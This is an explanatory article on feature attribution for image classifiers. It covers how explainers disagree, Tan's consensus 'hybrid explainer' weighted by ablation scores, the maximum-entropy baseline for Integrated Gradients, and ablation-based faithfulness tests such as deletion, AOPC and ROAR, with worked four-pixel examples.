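# Combining many attribution methods to approximate a missing true explanation

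## Attribution methods and the missing true explanation

A feature attribution method, or explainer, scores each part of a trained machine-learning model's input by how much it contributed to a particular output. For images, the scores form a saliency map, usually displayed as a heat map over the picture. Developers use these maps to find faults in their models, and a map could show a doctor which part of a scan led a network to its diagnosis. Dozens of explainers exist, and they often give different maps for the same prediction. For real neural networks, there is usually no correct map to check them against. One way around this is to combine many explainers' maps into a single consensus map and use it in place of the missing correct one.

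Suppose an image classifier, a neural network that sorts pictures into categories, receives a 224-by-224-pixel photograph of a cabbage butterfly on a leaf. The network computes a score for each category, and "cabbage butterfly" scores highest. An explainer applied to this prediction returns 50,176 numbers, one per pixel. A large positive number on a wing pixel means that, according to the explainer, the pixel raised the butterfly score, while a negative number means that it lowered the score. Some explainers report only the size of the effect, not its sign.

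### How the main families compute a map

The oldest family of methods uses derivatives. If *F*(*x*) is the network's butterfly score for the photograph *x*, and *x*ᵢ is the value of pixel *i*, then the gradient ∂*F*/∂*x*ᵢ is the rate at which the score changes when that pixel changes very slightly. The simplest saliency map consists of the absolute values of these rates. Such maps tend to be noisy, so SmoothGrad makes many copies of the photograph, adds random noise to each, and averages their gradients. Guided Backpropagation alters the backward calculation of the gradient so that each ReLU (a unit that outputs zero for any negative input) passes back only positive signals, and only if the unit was active on this photograph.

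Gradients go wrong where the score has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a network with a single input whose output climbs from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1, and then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so the gradient map gives the input no credit, although the output would have been 0 without it. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight line that starts from a supposedly uninformative input, the baseline *x*′:

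$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

As α runs from 0 to 1, the input changes gradually from the baseline into the real photograph. In the one-input example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the score is 2 × ½ = 1, the full change in the output. In general, the scores of all pixels add up to *F*(*x*) − *F*(*x*′), a property called completeness. In practice, 20 to 300 gradient calculations are enough to approximate the integral.

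For images, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a black picture as the baseline. Wherever a pixel equals the baseline, the factor in front of the integral is zero, so the black spots on the butterfly's wings get no credit, however much the network relies on them. Researchers also use white, blurred and random baselines, and each gives a different map.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and DeepLIFT start from the butterfly score and pass it back through the network layer by layer, dividing each unit's share among the units that feed it, until the shares reach the pixels. LRP has several versions, which use different rules for dividing the shares. DeepLIFT divides the difference between a unit's activity on the photograph and its activity on a reference input. Sundararajan and colleagues object that either method can give different maps for two networks that produce identical outputs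 on every input.

Class activation maps are coarser than gradient maps. Inside a convolutional network, the photograph becomes a stack of small grids, each of which responds to some visual pattern. Grad-CAM takes the stack from a late layer, weights each grid by the average gradient of the butterfly score over its cells, adds the grids together and sets negative values to zero. The result may have only 7 by 7 cells, and software then enlarges it to the size of the photograph, which produces smooth patches rather than the specks seen in a gradient map.

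The remaining family of methods needs no access to the network's interior. Occlusion slides a grey square across the picture and records how far the score drops at each position. RISE hides random parts of the picture thousands of times and averages the masks, giving more weight to those that left the score high. LIME divides the picture into regions, switches random subsets of them off, and fits a simple linear model to the resulting scores, whose coefficients are the explanation. SHAP uses the Shapley value from game theory. It scores each region by the average change in output when that region is added to those already present, taken over every possible order of adding the regions. There are far too many orders to evaluate them all, so versions such as KernelSHAP estimate the average from samples.

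### How far the maps disagree

Attribution methods disagree even when there are only a few features to score. In *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025) ran four explainers on a neural network's classification of one patient as diabetic. SHAP and Integrated Gradients both scored the patient's glucose level as evidence for diabetes, but SHAP scored body mass index as evidence against it, while Integrated Gradients scored it as evidence in favour.

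Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, measured disagreement between explainers more widely, using six explainers on tables, news text and photographs. One of their measures is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two explainers rank the features in the same order, 0 when the orders are unrelated and −1 when one order reverses the other. For the network ResNet-18 on photographs, the correlation was 0.898 between LIME and KernelSHAP but 0.001 between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad.

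Those two figures are hard to compare. LIME and KernelSHAP both fit linear models to partly hidden inputs, and here they only had to rank the regions of a ready-made segmentation, whereas Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad had to rank every pixel. On tabular data, plain gradients agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and Integrated Gradients agreed strongly with the gradient multiplied by the input, but agreement between these two pairs was poor. Multiplying by the input, or by its distance from a baseline, changes what the score measures, so some of the disagreement may come from explainers computing different quantities. On news text, agreement was poor almost throughout. For most pairs of explainers, fewer than a tenth of the 11 top-ranked words held the same rank in both explanations.

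Explainers still disagree on newer models. Zhou, Huang and Li (2026), in *Position*, ran five explainers on three large networks trained on DNA, which had to predict where certain proteins bind. Averaged over models and proteins, no pair of explainers had a rank correlation above 0.373, and one pair fell slightly below zero. They also compared the 20 positions that each explainer ranked highest. Of the ten pairs, DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients overlapped most, with a Jaccard similarity (shared positions divided by all positions in either list) of 0.494, which corresponds to roughly 13 shared positions out of 20.

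Some explainers do agree. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026), a study of how well people can interpret vision models, scored participants' clicks against RISE maps, which it treated as the truth. It then checked that choice with HSIC, another method that hides parts of the image. The peaks of the HSIC maps fell in high-scoring areas of the RISE maps, with median scores between 0.889 and 0.949. The check covers only the peak of each map, and because both methods perturb the input, it would miss an error they share.

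Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, of whom 22 almost always used several explainers on the same prediction and 21 had often seen them disagree. In a separate survey, 14 respondents described how they handled disagreement at work. Half relied on personal rules of thumb, such as choosing a favourite algorithm or the one from the more recent paper, and about a third had no method.

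### Why the true explanation is missing

Anyone who has the network's file can read every weight and repeat every calculation that led to the butterfly score, but no step of the calculation contains a separate share of the score for each pixel. In a linear model, the score is a weighted sum of pixel values, so pixel *i* contributes its weight times its difference from the baseline. In a deep network, the effect of one wing pixel depends on the values of many others, and there is no obvious way to divide their joint effect among them.

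This also makes errors hard to trace. If a map highlights the leaf, the explainer may have failed, or the classifier may have learned that cabbage butterflies tend to sit on leaves. Sundararajan and colleagues report that none of the empirical tests they could think of could distinguish between a faulty explainer, a faulty model and side effects of altering the input.

Without a true explanation to compare against, researchers have often used the outline of the object, assuming that a good map of a butterfly photograph should highlight the butterfly. This is still common, and *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (2026) includes the share of positive attribution inside object masks among its measures. Such scores depend heavily on how they are calculated. In *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues tested 13 explainers on eight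 networks. They first checked whether a map's highest point fell inside a box around the object. Grad-CAM scored a perfect 1.00 on three of the networks, but a random point would have scored about 0.6 because the boxes were large and central. For the gradient and Grad-CAM families, they then measured what fraction of a map lay within the object's exact outline. None of these explainers exceeded 0.60 on any network, compared with 0.18 for a random map.

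Even the best of these maps placed two-fifths of their weight off the object. Nishankar and colleagues rightly treat that as poor localisation. Whether it is also poor explanation depends on how much the networks used the background, which the object's outline doesn't show. In the butterfly photograph, Integrated Gradients highlights parts of the leaf, and Sundararajan and colleagues suggest that this context may have contributed to the prediction.

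Rawal and colleagues generalize the objection. An annotation describes the picture, so it stays the same whichever model is under study. If one classifier relies on the wings and another on the leaf, their true explanations must differ, yet the same map would score well for both when compared with the butterfly's outline.

Better annotations, even ones confirmed in a laboratory, do not supply the missing true explanation. Zhou and colleagues compared attribution maps with experimentally confirmed positions of protein binding sites. For the protein CTCF, most maps overlapped well with the known sites. For two others, SP1 and TBP, the overlap was close to zero with every explainer. These two proteins bind in stretches of DNA with an unusual mix of letters, and the researchers chose them because a network could predict binding from the mix alone. If the networks did so, a map that misses the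 binding site might be correct about the network but useless to a biologist.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate two properties that evaluations of explainers often mix up. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the way the model reached its output. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. A map that neatly covers the butterfly is plausible but may not be faithful.

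They argue against using human judgement to test faithfulness. People need the explanation because they do not know how the model reached its output, so they can only judge whether the explanation looks sensible. Human annotations have the same defect, most obviously when the model is wrong. If the classifier calls the butterfly a moth, the annotator's outline of a butterfly does not show what caused the mistake.

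Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that an explanation can help people make better decisions without being faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words whenever a text model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust predictions with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model works.

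Bitew, Almaw and colleagues (2026) come close to this situation in a malaria study, *Explainable Deep Learning for Malaria Parasite Detection and Species Differentiation*. They ran Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP on 2,847 image crops from blood smears, and counted a map as supporting a prediction if it overlapped sufficiently with the annotated parasite. Predictions supported by at least two maps were correct 86.2% of the time, compared with 78.9% for the rest. This could help a laboratory decide which cases to check by hand. But the result is weak evidence about faithfulness, because the annotation marks only where the parasite is, not which of its features the networks used to tell malaria species apart.

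Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any explainer will be completely faithful, since an explanation simplifies the model and so loses information. They recommend asking how faithful an explainer is, and for which models and inputs. This matters when approximating the true explanation, because an approximation is worth having if it is closer than the alternatives.

### Combining the explainers

When Krishna and colleagues showed people two conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on, one answered, "I would combine both". This is reasonable because if explainers have different errors, the errors may partly cancel, and whatever appears in most of the maps is more likely to be real. *Fusion-CAM* (2026), a method that merges class activation maps, follows this reasoning and treats overlap between two maps as a likely sign of reliable evidence. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based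 xAI* (2026) warns that explainers can agree closely and all be wrong.

Tan (2022), in *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients*, took the idea much further. Tan wanted to know which baseline gives Integrated Gradients its most accurate maps, and began with small artificial tables built so that the relevant features were known. For handwritten digits, where the relevant features were not known, Tan built a "hybrid explainer" from 17 existing ones. Tan did not use the outline of the digit as the truth because the network might also draw on the background. An ablation test set each explainer's weight by removing the features its map ranked highest and measuring the change in the model's output. Tan used the weighted combination of the maps as the approximate true explanation, and judged each baseline by how closely its Integrated Gradients map matched it.

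## A consensus map weighted by test scores, step by step

Tan describes how to build the hybrid explainer in a single paragraph of the paper's supplement. Every explainer in the pool works backwards from the network's output. The pool includes plain gradients, SmoothGrad, Guided Backpropagation, Integrated Gradients, LRP and DeepLIFT. It also includes two forms of Taylor decomposition, which approximates a network by linear functions and uses their terms as scores. It does not include LIME, SHAP, RISE or occlusion, which hide parts of the picture.

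### The recipe

The first step is to run every explainer on every image in the test set. Tan worked with MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 10,000 test images, so 17 explainers would produce 170,000 maps. Let *A*ₖ(*x*) be the map that explainer *k* gives for image *x*, and *K* the number of explainers.

The ablation test then gives each map a score, *s*ₖ(*x*), which increases with the change in the network's output. The scores form a table with one row per explainer and one column per image.

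Next, the scores become weights. Dividing each explainer's score by the total for that image makes the weights add up to 1:

$$w_k(x) = \frac{s_k(x)}{\sum_{l=1}^{K} s_l(x)}$$

The last step multiplies each map by its weight and adds up the results, pixel by pixel, to give the consensus map *C*(*x*):

$$C(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k(x)\,A_k(x)$$

Tan gives the recipe only in words, and these formulas are the simplest way to write it down.

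Tan thinks of the sum as a vote. Contributions add up when most explainers give a pixel a positive score, and cancel when some scores are positive and others negative. Canceling removes some errors, but it also removes information about which pixels the explainers disagreed on. A pixel that two equally weighted explainers score at +0.3 and −0.3 ends up at zero, and so does a pixel that both score at zero.

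### A four-pixel example

Suppose an image has four pixels, and three explainers, A, B and C, have each produced a map whose scores add up to 1. An ablation test gives the maps scores of 0.16, 0.24 and 0.40. Dividing each score by the total, 0.80, gives weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. If the maps score the first pixel 0.6, 0.1 and 0.5, its consensus score is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.40. A different ablation test might give the maps scores of 0.16, 0.48 and 0.16, which would change the weights to 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2.

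| Map | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explainer A | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Explainer B | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Explainer C | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Consensus, weights 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.23 |
| Consensus, weights 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 0.14 |

The three maps are the same in both cases, but the most important pixel differs. With these maps, pixel 1's consensus score exceeds pixel 2's by 0.4 minus B's weight, regardless of how A and C split the remaining weight. Once B's weight passes 0.4, pixel 2 ranks first, even though two of the three explainers rank pixel 1 first. A plain average, with a weight of one third each, gives (0.40, 0.33, 0.10, 0.17), so pixel 1 ranks first.

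### Gaps in the recipe

Anyone rebuilding the hybrid explainer would have to guess at several details, including whether the weights vary from image to image. The formula above gives each explainer a new weight for every image, so it counts for more where it scored well. Tan may instead have averaged each explainer's scores over the whole test set and used one weight throughout. If one explainer scores 0.9 on the first image and 0.3 on the second, and another does the reverse, their separate weights are 0.75 and 0.25 on the first image and swap on the second. With averaged scores, both explainers get a weight of 0.5 on both images.

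Tan's statement that the normalisation was done "for each explainer on the test set" could also mean that each explainer's scores were divided by that explainer's own total over all the images. An explainer that scored 0.4 on every image would then have the same weight as one that scored 0.1 on every image, so the ablation scores would no longer give the better explainer more weight. Tan probably did not do this, because it would defeat the purpose of the weights.

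Tan describes normalising the scores but not the maps, so the scale of the maps is also unclear. In the four-pixel example every map adds up to 1, but real explainers return numbers of very different sizes. An Integrated Gradients map has a fixed total, for example, whereas a plain gradient map does not. If every value in explainer B's map were ten times larger, the first set of weights would give pixel 1 a consensus score of 0.67 and pixel 2 a score of 2.19, so B would decide the result despite its weight of only 0.3.

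Tan calls the ablation test "simple" and does not say what value replaces each removed pixel. Elsewhere in the paper, Tan lists several candidates from earlier work, including zero, the smallest value in the picture, the pixel's own value with its sign reversed, and a blurred version of the picture. Tan criticises all of them because they may leave information behind, and proposes a new ablation test with a new replacement value. The word "simple" suggests that the weights came from one of the older tests, but Tan does not confirm this. It is also unclear how Tan handles negative scores, which can arise when removing pixels makes the network more confident. A negative weight would reverse the ranking of pixels in the explainer's map.

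Even the size of the pool is uncertain, because the supplement gives the number of explainers as 17 but its table lists only 15. One of these, LRP-αβ, is a rule with two adjustable numbers, and Tan scores two versions of it separately in other tables. Counting both would bring the total to 16. The 17th might be a second version of Integrated Gradients, since the table does not specify a baseline for that method. The missing baseline matters more than the miscount, because Tan built the hybrid explainer to find out which baseline Integrated Gradients should use.

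### The maximum-entropy baseline

The choice of baseline can make a large difference to Integrated Gradients. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) compares three baselines on 500 photographs, using the ResNet18 network. On the DiffID measure, where higher is better, Integrated Gradients scored 0.156 with an all-zero picture, 0.272 with a picture of average colour and 0.304 with a blurred copy of the photograph.

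A baseline should contain no information, but views differ on what that means. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) states that the choice of baseline determines what counts as the absence of a feature. Tan points out that most baselines are uninformative only to people. A black picture looks empty to us, but for a network that sorts black pictures from white ones, it is a perfect example of one category. Some baselines also contain traces of the picture being explained. The maximum-distance baseline replaces every pixel with the colour farthest from its own, which leaves the outline of the object visible.

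Tan wanted a baseline that was uninformative to the network itself, and proposed the input that leaves the network least certain. A classifier's last step, the softmax, turns its scores for the categories into probabilities. Entropy measures how evenly those probabilities are spread. For probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ it is

$$H(p) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i \log p_i$$

With ten digits to choose from and natural logarithms, entropy is highest, at about 2.30, when the network gives each digit a probability of 0.1. If the network gives one digit a probability of 0.99 and spreads the rest evenly, entropy is only about 0.08. The maximum-entropy baseline is the input *x* with the highest entropy, where *f*(*x*) stands for the network's scores:

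$$B = \arg\max_x \, H\big(\mathrm{softmax}(f(x))\big)$$

To find the baseline, Tan starts from some input and repeatedly adjusts the pixels in the direction that raises the entropy. This has to happen only once per network, because the same baseline is used for every image. A simpler version requires all pixels to have the same value, so the baseline is plain grey and the search is only for the right shade. The consensus map experiment used this version to save computing time.

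Without the restriction to plain grey, the definition doesn't identify a single picture. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, and making ten probabilities equal imposes only nine conditions, so if one picture meets them, a vast number of others usually will too. Searches from different starting points could therefore find different baselines, all equally uninformative by this standard, and these could produce different maps.

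Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025) encounter the same difficulty with a different approach in *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*. They argue that a neutral input must lie on the network's decision boundary, where the network favors no category over another. For two categories, this is the same as maximum entropy, since both require probabilities of one half. They note that baselines that are all neutral in this sense can still give very different attributions. They therefore sample many points on the boundary and choose one for each input, whereas Tan uses one baseline for all inputs. They tested the method only on synthetic data, and they say that earlier work offers no general solution.

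High entropy may also mean only that the network never saw anything like a plain grey picture in training. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* raises a related problem with the zero baseline. The path from that baseline to the real input starts among inputs unlike the training data, where training has not constrained the gradients. The same could be true of a path that starts from a plain grey picture, whatever the entropy of the network's prediction.

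### The result on handwritten digits

On Tan's artificial tables, the baseline that gave the most accurate maps was close to the one with the highest entropy. Tan then used the consensus map to check whether the same holds for handwritten digits.

Tan's dissertation, *Evaluable Explainability and Applications to 3D Vision* (2025), reworks the paper and describes the procedure in more detail. The candidate baselines are plain grey images whose shades cover the range of pixel values in the data. For each of 100 randomly chosen test images per network, Tan computes one Integrated Gradients map per candidate, using 100 steps along the path, and selects the candidate whose map has the highest Spearman's rank correlation with the consensus map. Tan then plots how often each shade is selected, alongside the network's entropy at each shade. If the maximum-entropy baseline is the best one, the two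 plots should peak at the same shade.

In the four-pixel example, which baseline scores better depends on the consensus map. Suppose a dark baseline gives the map (0.50, 0.30, 0.05, 0.15) and a lighter one gives (0.30, 0.50, 0.05, 0.15). The dark baseline's map has a rank correlation of 1 with the first consensus map, and the lighter baseline's map has 0.8, so the dark baseline scores better. With the second consensus map, the two correlations are swapped and the lighter baseline scores better.

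Tan ran the experiment on four networks. In the first two, one fully connected and one convolutional, the winning shade was almost the same as the shade of highest entropy. In both networks, that shade was also close to zero. Tan had rescaled the pixels so that black was −0.42 and white was 2.82, which makes zero a dark grey, about 13% of the way from black to white. The match could therefore mean that maximum entropy makes a good baseline, or only that dark grey does.

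To distinguish between these explanations, Tan added two networks whose entropy peaked well away from zero. The winning shades matched the entropy peak less closely in these networks, moving in the same direction as the peak but not clustering tightly around it. Tan treats this movement as support for the maximum-entropy baseline, and it does count against the idea that zero is always best.

One of the two extra networks adds less evidence than it seems to, because it is the first fully connected network adapted to shifted inputs. Tan added a constant *c* to every pixel of the data and adjusted the first layer to compensate, so the new network *f*₂ satisfies *f*₂(*x* + *c*) = *f*(*x*). Its entropy curve is the old curve shifted by *c*. Its Integrated Gradients map with baseline *b* + *c* is identical to the old network's map with baseline *b*, because the path passes through the same predictions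 and gradients. If the consensus maps had also stayed the same, the winning shades would have had to shift by exactly *c*, whether or not entropy is related to good baselines.

The weaker match suggests that the consensus maps changed. Some methods in the pool would cause this. For example, the simple form of Taylor decomposition multiplies each gradient by the pixel's value, so adding a constant to the pixels changes the product. The weights could also change if the ablation test kept its old replacement value. The random choice of images may account for some of the difference. In any case, the procedure seems to have produced different approximate truths for two networks that make the same predictions on corresponding images.

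This leaves the second convolutional network, which had a more complex architecture, as the only separate test with an entropy peak far from zero. One network and 100 images are little evidence. The plots also count only wins, so a shade that narrowly beats the next counts as much as one that wins easily, and they do not show how closely the winning maps resembled the consensus.

A later paper, *FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026), uses the maximum-entropy idea without a consensus map, applying it to the network's predictions instead of to a picture. The method changes the photograph in small steps, so that the predicted probabilities move towards an even spread over all the categories, and adds up the gradients along the way. The end of the path serves as the baseline picture, so nobody has to choose one in advance. One of the paper's measures is how well the size of the scores matches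 the change in the network's confidence as pixels return to the picture. On ResNet-18, *FRInGe* scored 0.597 on this measure, compared with 0.443 for Integrated Gradients, and it beat ten existing methods on five of six networks.

It is hard to say how much of this improvement comes from maximum entropy, because Martino and Tschiatschek also changed the path and added a smoothing step. When they removed the smoothing but kept the maximum-entropy target, the scores fell. Among the existing methods, one that uses a path of blurred pictures did best on two standard tests that insert or delete pixels. Martino and Tschiatschek suggest that it may have benefited because the tests remove pixels by blurring them.

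### The trend of the majority

Tan says that the hybrid explainer cannot precisely recover the true explanation, but that the combined map captures the trend "given by the majority of explainers". The method does not quite guarantee this. With weights from an ablation test, the map follows whichever explainers hold most of the weight, and these may not be the majority. In the second case of the four-pixel example, the consensus followed explainer B against the other two.

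The majority also depends on which methods are in the pool. Tan's pool contains five or six versions of LRP and no methods that hide parts of the image, so a different selection could have produced a different trend.

In *The Generalizability of Explanations*, Tan (2023) returned to the problem of judging explainers without a true explanation, but did not use a consensus map. Tan trained a second network to predict an explainer's maps from the images, assuming that a good explainer follows rules that a network can learn. LIME scored 0.103 for learnability when it used only 10 altered copies of each image, which makes its maps erratic, and 0.553 when it used 500. An explainer that gave every image the same map would be very easy to learn, so Tan also checked whether maps for the same digit resemble each other more than maps for different digits do.

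The hybrid explainer reappears in Tan's dissertation with the same caveat, but Tan now describes it as an average of the explanations from the four families of methods and does not mention ablation scores. If this means a plain average, the explanations are no longer weighted, although the dissertation reports the same match with maximum entropy. On the plots, the winning baselines are now those closest to the "hybrid explanations", which the paper had labelled "(approximated) ground truth explanations".

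## Scoring each explainer with an ablation test

The hybrid explainer takes its weights from an ablation test, so a poor test gives the most weight to the wrong explainers. All such tests assume that if a map correctly identifies the pixels behind a prediction, removing those pixels should change the output more than removing others would. The tests differ in how they remove pixels, how many they remove, and how they turn the changes into a single number.

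### Deletion, insertion and related scores

In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) describe two tests that are now common. The deletion test removes pixels, starting with those the map ranks highest, and records the probability of the predicted category after each step. With a good map, the probability falls quickly, so the area under the curve is small. The insertion test starts from an empty or blurred picture and restores the pixels in the same order. With a good map, the probability rises quickly, so the area is large.

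Let *p* be the probability of the original category and *d* the number of pixels. If *x*₋ₖ is the image without its *k* top-ranked pixels, and *x*₊ₖ is the image with only those pixels, the two areas are averages over all the steps:

$$\mathrm{Deletion} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d} p(x_{-k}) \qquad\qquad \mathrm{Insertion} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d} p(x_{+k})$$

An older score, the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), comes from Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*. It averages the drop in the network's output *f* over the first *L* removals, and then over all images:

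$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=0}^{L}\big(f(x) - f(x_{-k})\big)$$

In their experiments, each removal replaced a 9-by-9-pixel square with random values, and the test stopped after 100 squares, or 15.7% of the image. A higher AOPC score is better because it measures the drop.

The four-pixel image from the previous section shows how such a score works. Suppose the network gives the image's category a probability of 0.90. For each map, the test blackens the image's two highest-ranked pixels one at a time, taking the lower-numbered pixel first when two are tied.

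| Explainer | Pixels removed | Probability after one | Probability after two | Average drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, then 2 | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| B | 2, then 1 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.24 |
| C | 1, then 4 | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.40 |

These scores led to the weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. Explainer C scores highest because it ranks pixel 4 second, and the prediction drops sharply once pixels 1 and 4 are both removed. The AOPC formula also counts the starting point, where the drop is zero, so it would divide by three instead of two. That would shrink all three scores by the same factor, so the weights would not change.

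Deletion, insertion and AOPC use only the order of the pixels. A map that scores two pixels 0.9 and 0.1 does exactly as well as one that scores them 0.51 and 0.49. Infidelity, which *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) introduced, tests the sizes too. It subtracts a random change *I* from the image. The map *A* predicts that the output will fall by *A*ᵀ*I*, the sum of each pixel's change multiplied by its score. Infidelity is the average squared error of that prediction:

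$$\mathrm{INFD}(A) = \mathbb{E}_{I}\Big[\big(A^{\top} I - [f(x) - f(x - I)]\big)^2\Big]$$

Lower infidelity is better, and zero is perfect. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that, for any fixed distribution of random changes, the map with the lowest infidelity solves a least-squares problem. The choice of distribution therefore determines which map scores best, which is one reason to regard an ablation test as an attribution method itself.

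Faithfulness correlation is more forgiving about scale. It picks random sets *S* of *n* pixels, replaces each set with baseline values, and correlates the drop in output with the sum of the map's scores for that set:

$$\mathrm{FC}(A) = \mathrm{Corr}_{S}\Big(f(x) - f(x_{\setminus S}),\ \sum_{i \in S} A_i\Big)$$

Doubling every attribution in a perfect map would increase its infidelity but leave its faithfulness correlation at 1. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) write eight such metrics, including these two, in a common form. The metrics differ in which altered inputs they compare with the original, which responses count as favourable, and how they combine the results.

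### The replacement value

An image classifier usually needs a value for every pixel, so "removing" a pixel means giving it some other value. That value can introduce new evidence.

Suppose the test on the four-pixel image uses white paint instead of black. A lone white pixel at position 2 happens to look like part of another category, so the probability falls from 0.90 to 0.24. Painting pixel 1 white as well removes the resemblance, and the probability rises to 0.60. If the probability is 0.88 with only pixel 1 painted and 0.60 with pixels 1 and 4 painted, the three explainers score 0.16, 0.48 and 0.16. Explainer B's higher score comes from the paint, not from anything in the photograph. The weights become 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, and pixel 2 overtakes pixel 1 in the consensus map.

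Petsiuk and colleagues give a more realistic case. If the insertion test restores an oval region on a plain canvas, the network may classify it as a balloon. They therefore start from a blurred image, which has no such sharp edges. For deletion they prefer a constant colour, because a good classifier can often infer what a small blurred patch contained from its surroundings. Both choices are sensible, but they mean the two tests remove pixels in different ways.

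How much the replacement value matters depends on whether the scores are used to rank explainers or to weight them. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, scored three explainers on the network ConvNeXt, subtracting the deletion area from the insertion area. Their own method, Ra-NEM, came first, RISE second and Integrated Gradients third with noise, zeros and blur alike. The ranking therefore did not depend on which of these they used, although they had trained Ra-NEM to do well on these tests. Weights also depend on the sizes of the scores, which did change. With blur instead of noise, Ra-NEM's score fell from 0.429 to 0.261, while that of Integrated Gradients rose from 0.138 to 0.160. In a pool of these three, the weight of Integrated Gradients would increase from 17% to 26%.

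The choice between deletion and insertion also affects which explainers score well. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), which presents the HSIC method, points out that deletion favours sharp maps, because they make the score drop fast. Insertion favours spread-out maps, which restore more of the secondary evidence. HSIC does best on deletion and RISE on insertion, so a pool containing both would lean towards HSIC under deletion and towards RISE under insertion.

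### Images unlike the training data

Removing pixels also produces images unlike those the network was trained on. This difference alone may change the network's output, regardless of which pixels were removed.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this effect can be. Their ResNet-50 classified 76.68% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, accuracy fell to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. So the remaining pixels still held most of the information, and the original network failed largely because it had not been trained on such photographs.

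They solved this by retraining the network each time pixels are removed, a procedure they call ROAR, for "remove and retrain". An explainer ranks the pixels of every training and test image, and the top-ranked pixels, for example the top 10%, are replaced with the average colour. They then train a new network from scratch on the altered training images and test it on the altered test images. Lower accuracy indicates a better explainer.

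Hooker and colleagues used an artificial dataset with 16 features, only four of them informative, to show the benefit of retraining. They tested the worst possible ranking, which put the useless features at the top. Accuracy still fell quickly when they removed features without retraining the model, so the ranking looked good. When they retrained it, accuracy held up until three-quarters of the features were gone and they began removing the informative ones.

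On photographs, plain gradients, Integrated Gradients, Guided Backpropagation and SmoothGrad did no better than removing pixels at random. All four are in the hybrid explainer's pool. Two variants did far better than random. One, VarGrad, takes the variance of the noisy gradient maps, and the other is a version of SmoothGrad that squares the maps before averaging them.

ROAR takes a lot of computation. The full study trained five networks on each of 540 altered datasets, or 2,700 training runs, whereas a deletion test only has to run the existing network. ROAR also gives each explainer one score for a whole dataset, so it could not provide weights that vary from image to image.

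A more basic objection is that ROAR tests a different model. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that if accuracy drops, the removed pixels very probably mattered to the original network as well. The argument is weaker when accuracy does not drop. Suppose the butterfly classifier relies entirely on the wings, and a correct map highlights them. Without the wings, a retrained network could learn to recognise the butterfly from its antennae or the leaf, and the correct map would get a poor score. *GANMEX* (2020) makes the general point that ROAR measures how well an explainer finds the key features of the dataset, rather than those of a particular model.

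Retraining also favours maps of a certain shape. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) compared two ways of removing half of each image in a set of bird photographs. Retrained networks were 71% accurate when the removed pixels were scattered at random, but 28% accurate when they formed a single random rectangle. ROAR would therefore score the rectangle as a much better explanation, even though neither method used any information from the network.

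They then blurred the maps of real explainers, which makes the removed areas more compact. Blurring uses only the map, so it cannot add information about the network. Yet it improved the average ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, and the average score in 78 of 81 with ROAD, a later variant meant to reduce such side effects. In the extreme case, a dataset has two features and only the first determines the answer. A procedure that ignores the explainer and always removes the first feature then gets the best possible score.

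Rawal and colleagues use an alternative score, called AXE, that doesn't alter the input. Tan still altered the input but looked for a better replacement value.

### Tan's entropy-based test

Tan tested whether the usual replacement values still contain information a network can use. Using the convolutional network for handwritten digits, Tan adjusted an image in 1,000 small steps to minimize one digit's score, keeping every pixel within the normal range. The usual "empty" images, such as plain black, scored higher than many of the images produced during this process. Tan concludes that the empty images still contain some information.

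That doesn't quite follow. An image with a very low score for "3" may be an excellent picture of an 8, which is anything but empty. The experiment is better evidence that the score of one category is a poor measure of information, and here the remedy makes sense. The new test measures the entropy of all the probabilities, and treats information as its inverse:

$$I(x) \propto \frac{1}{H\big(\mathrm{softmax}(f(x))\big)}$$

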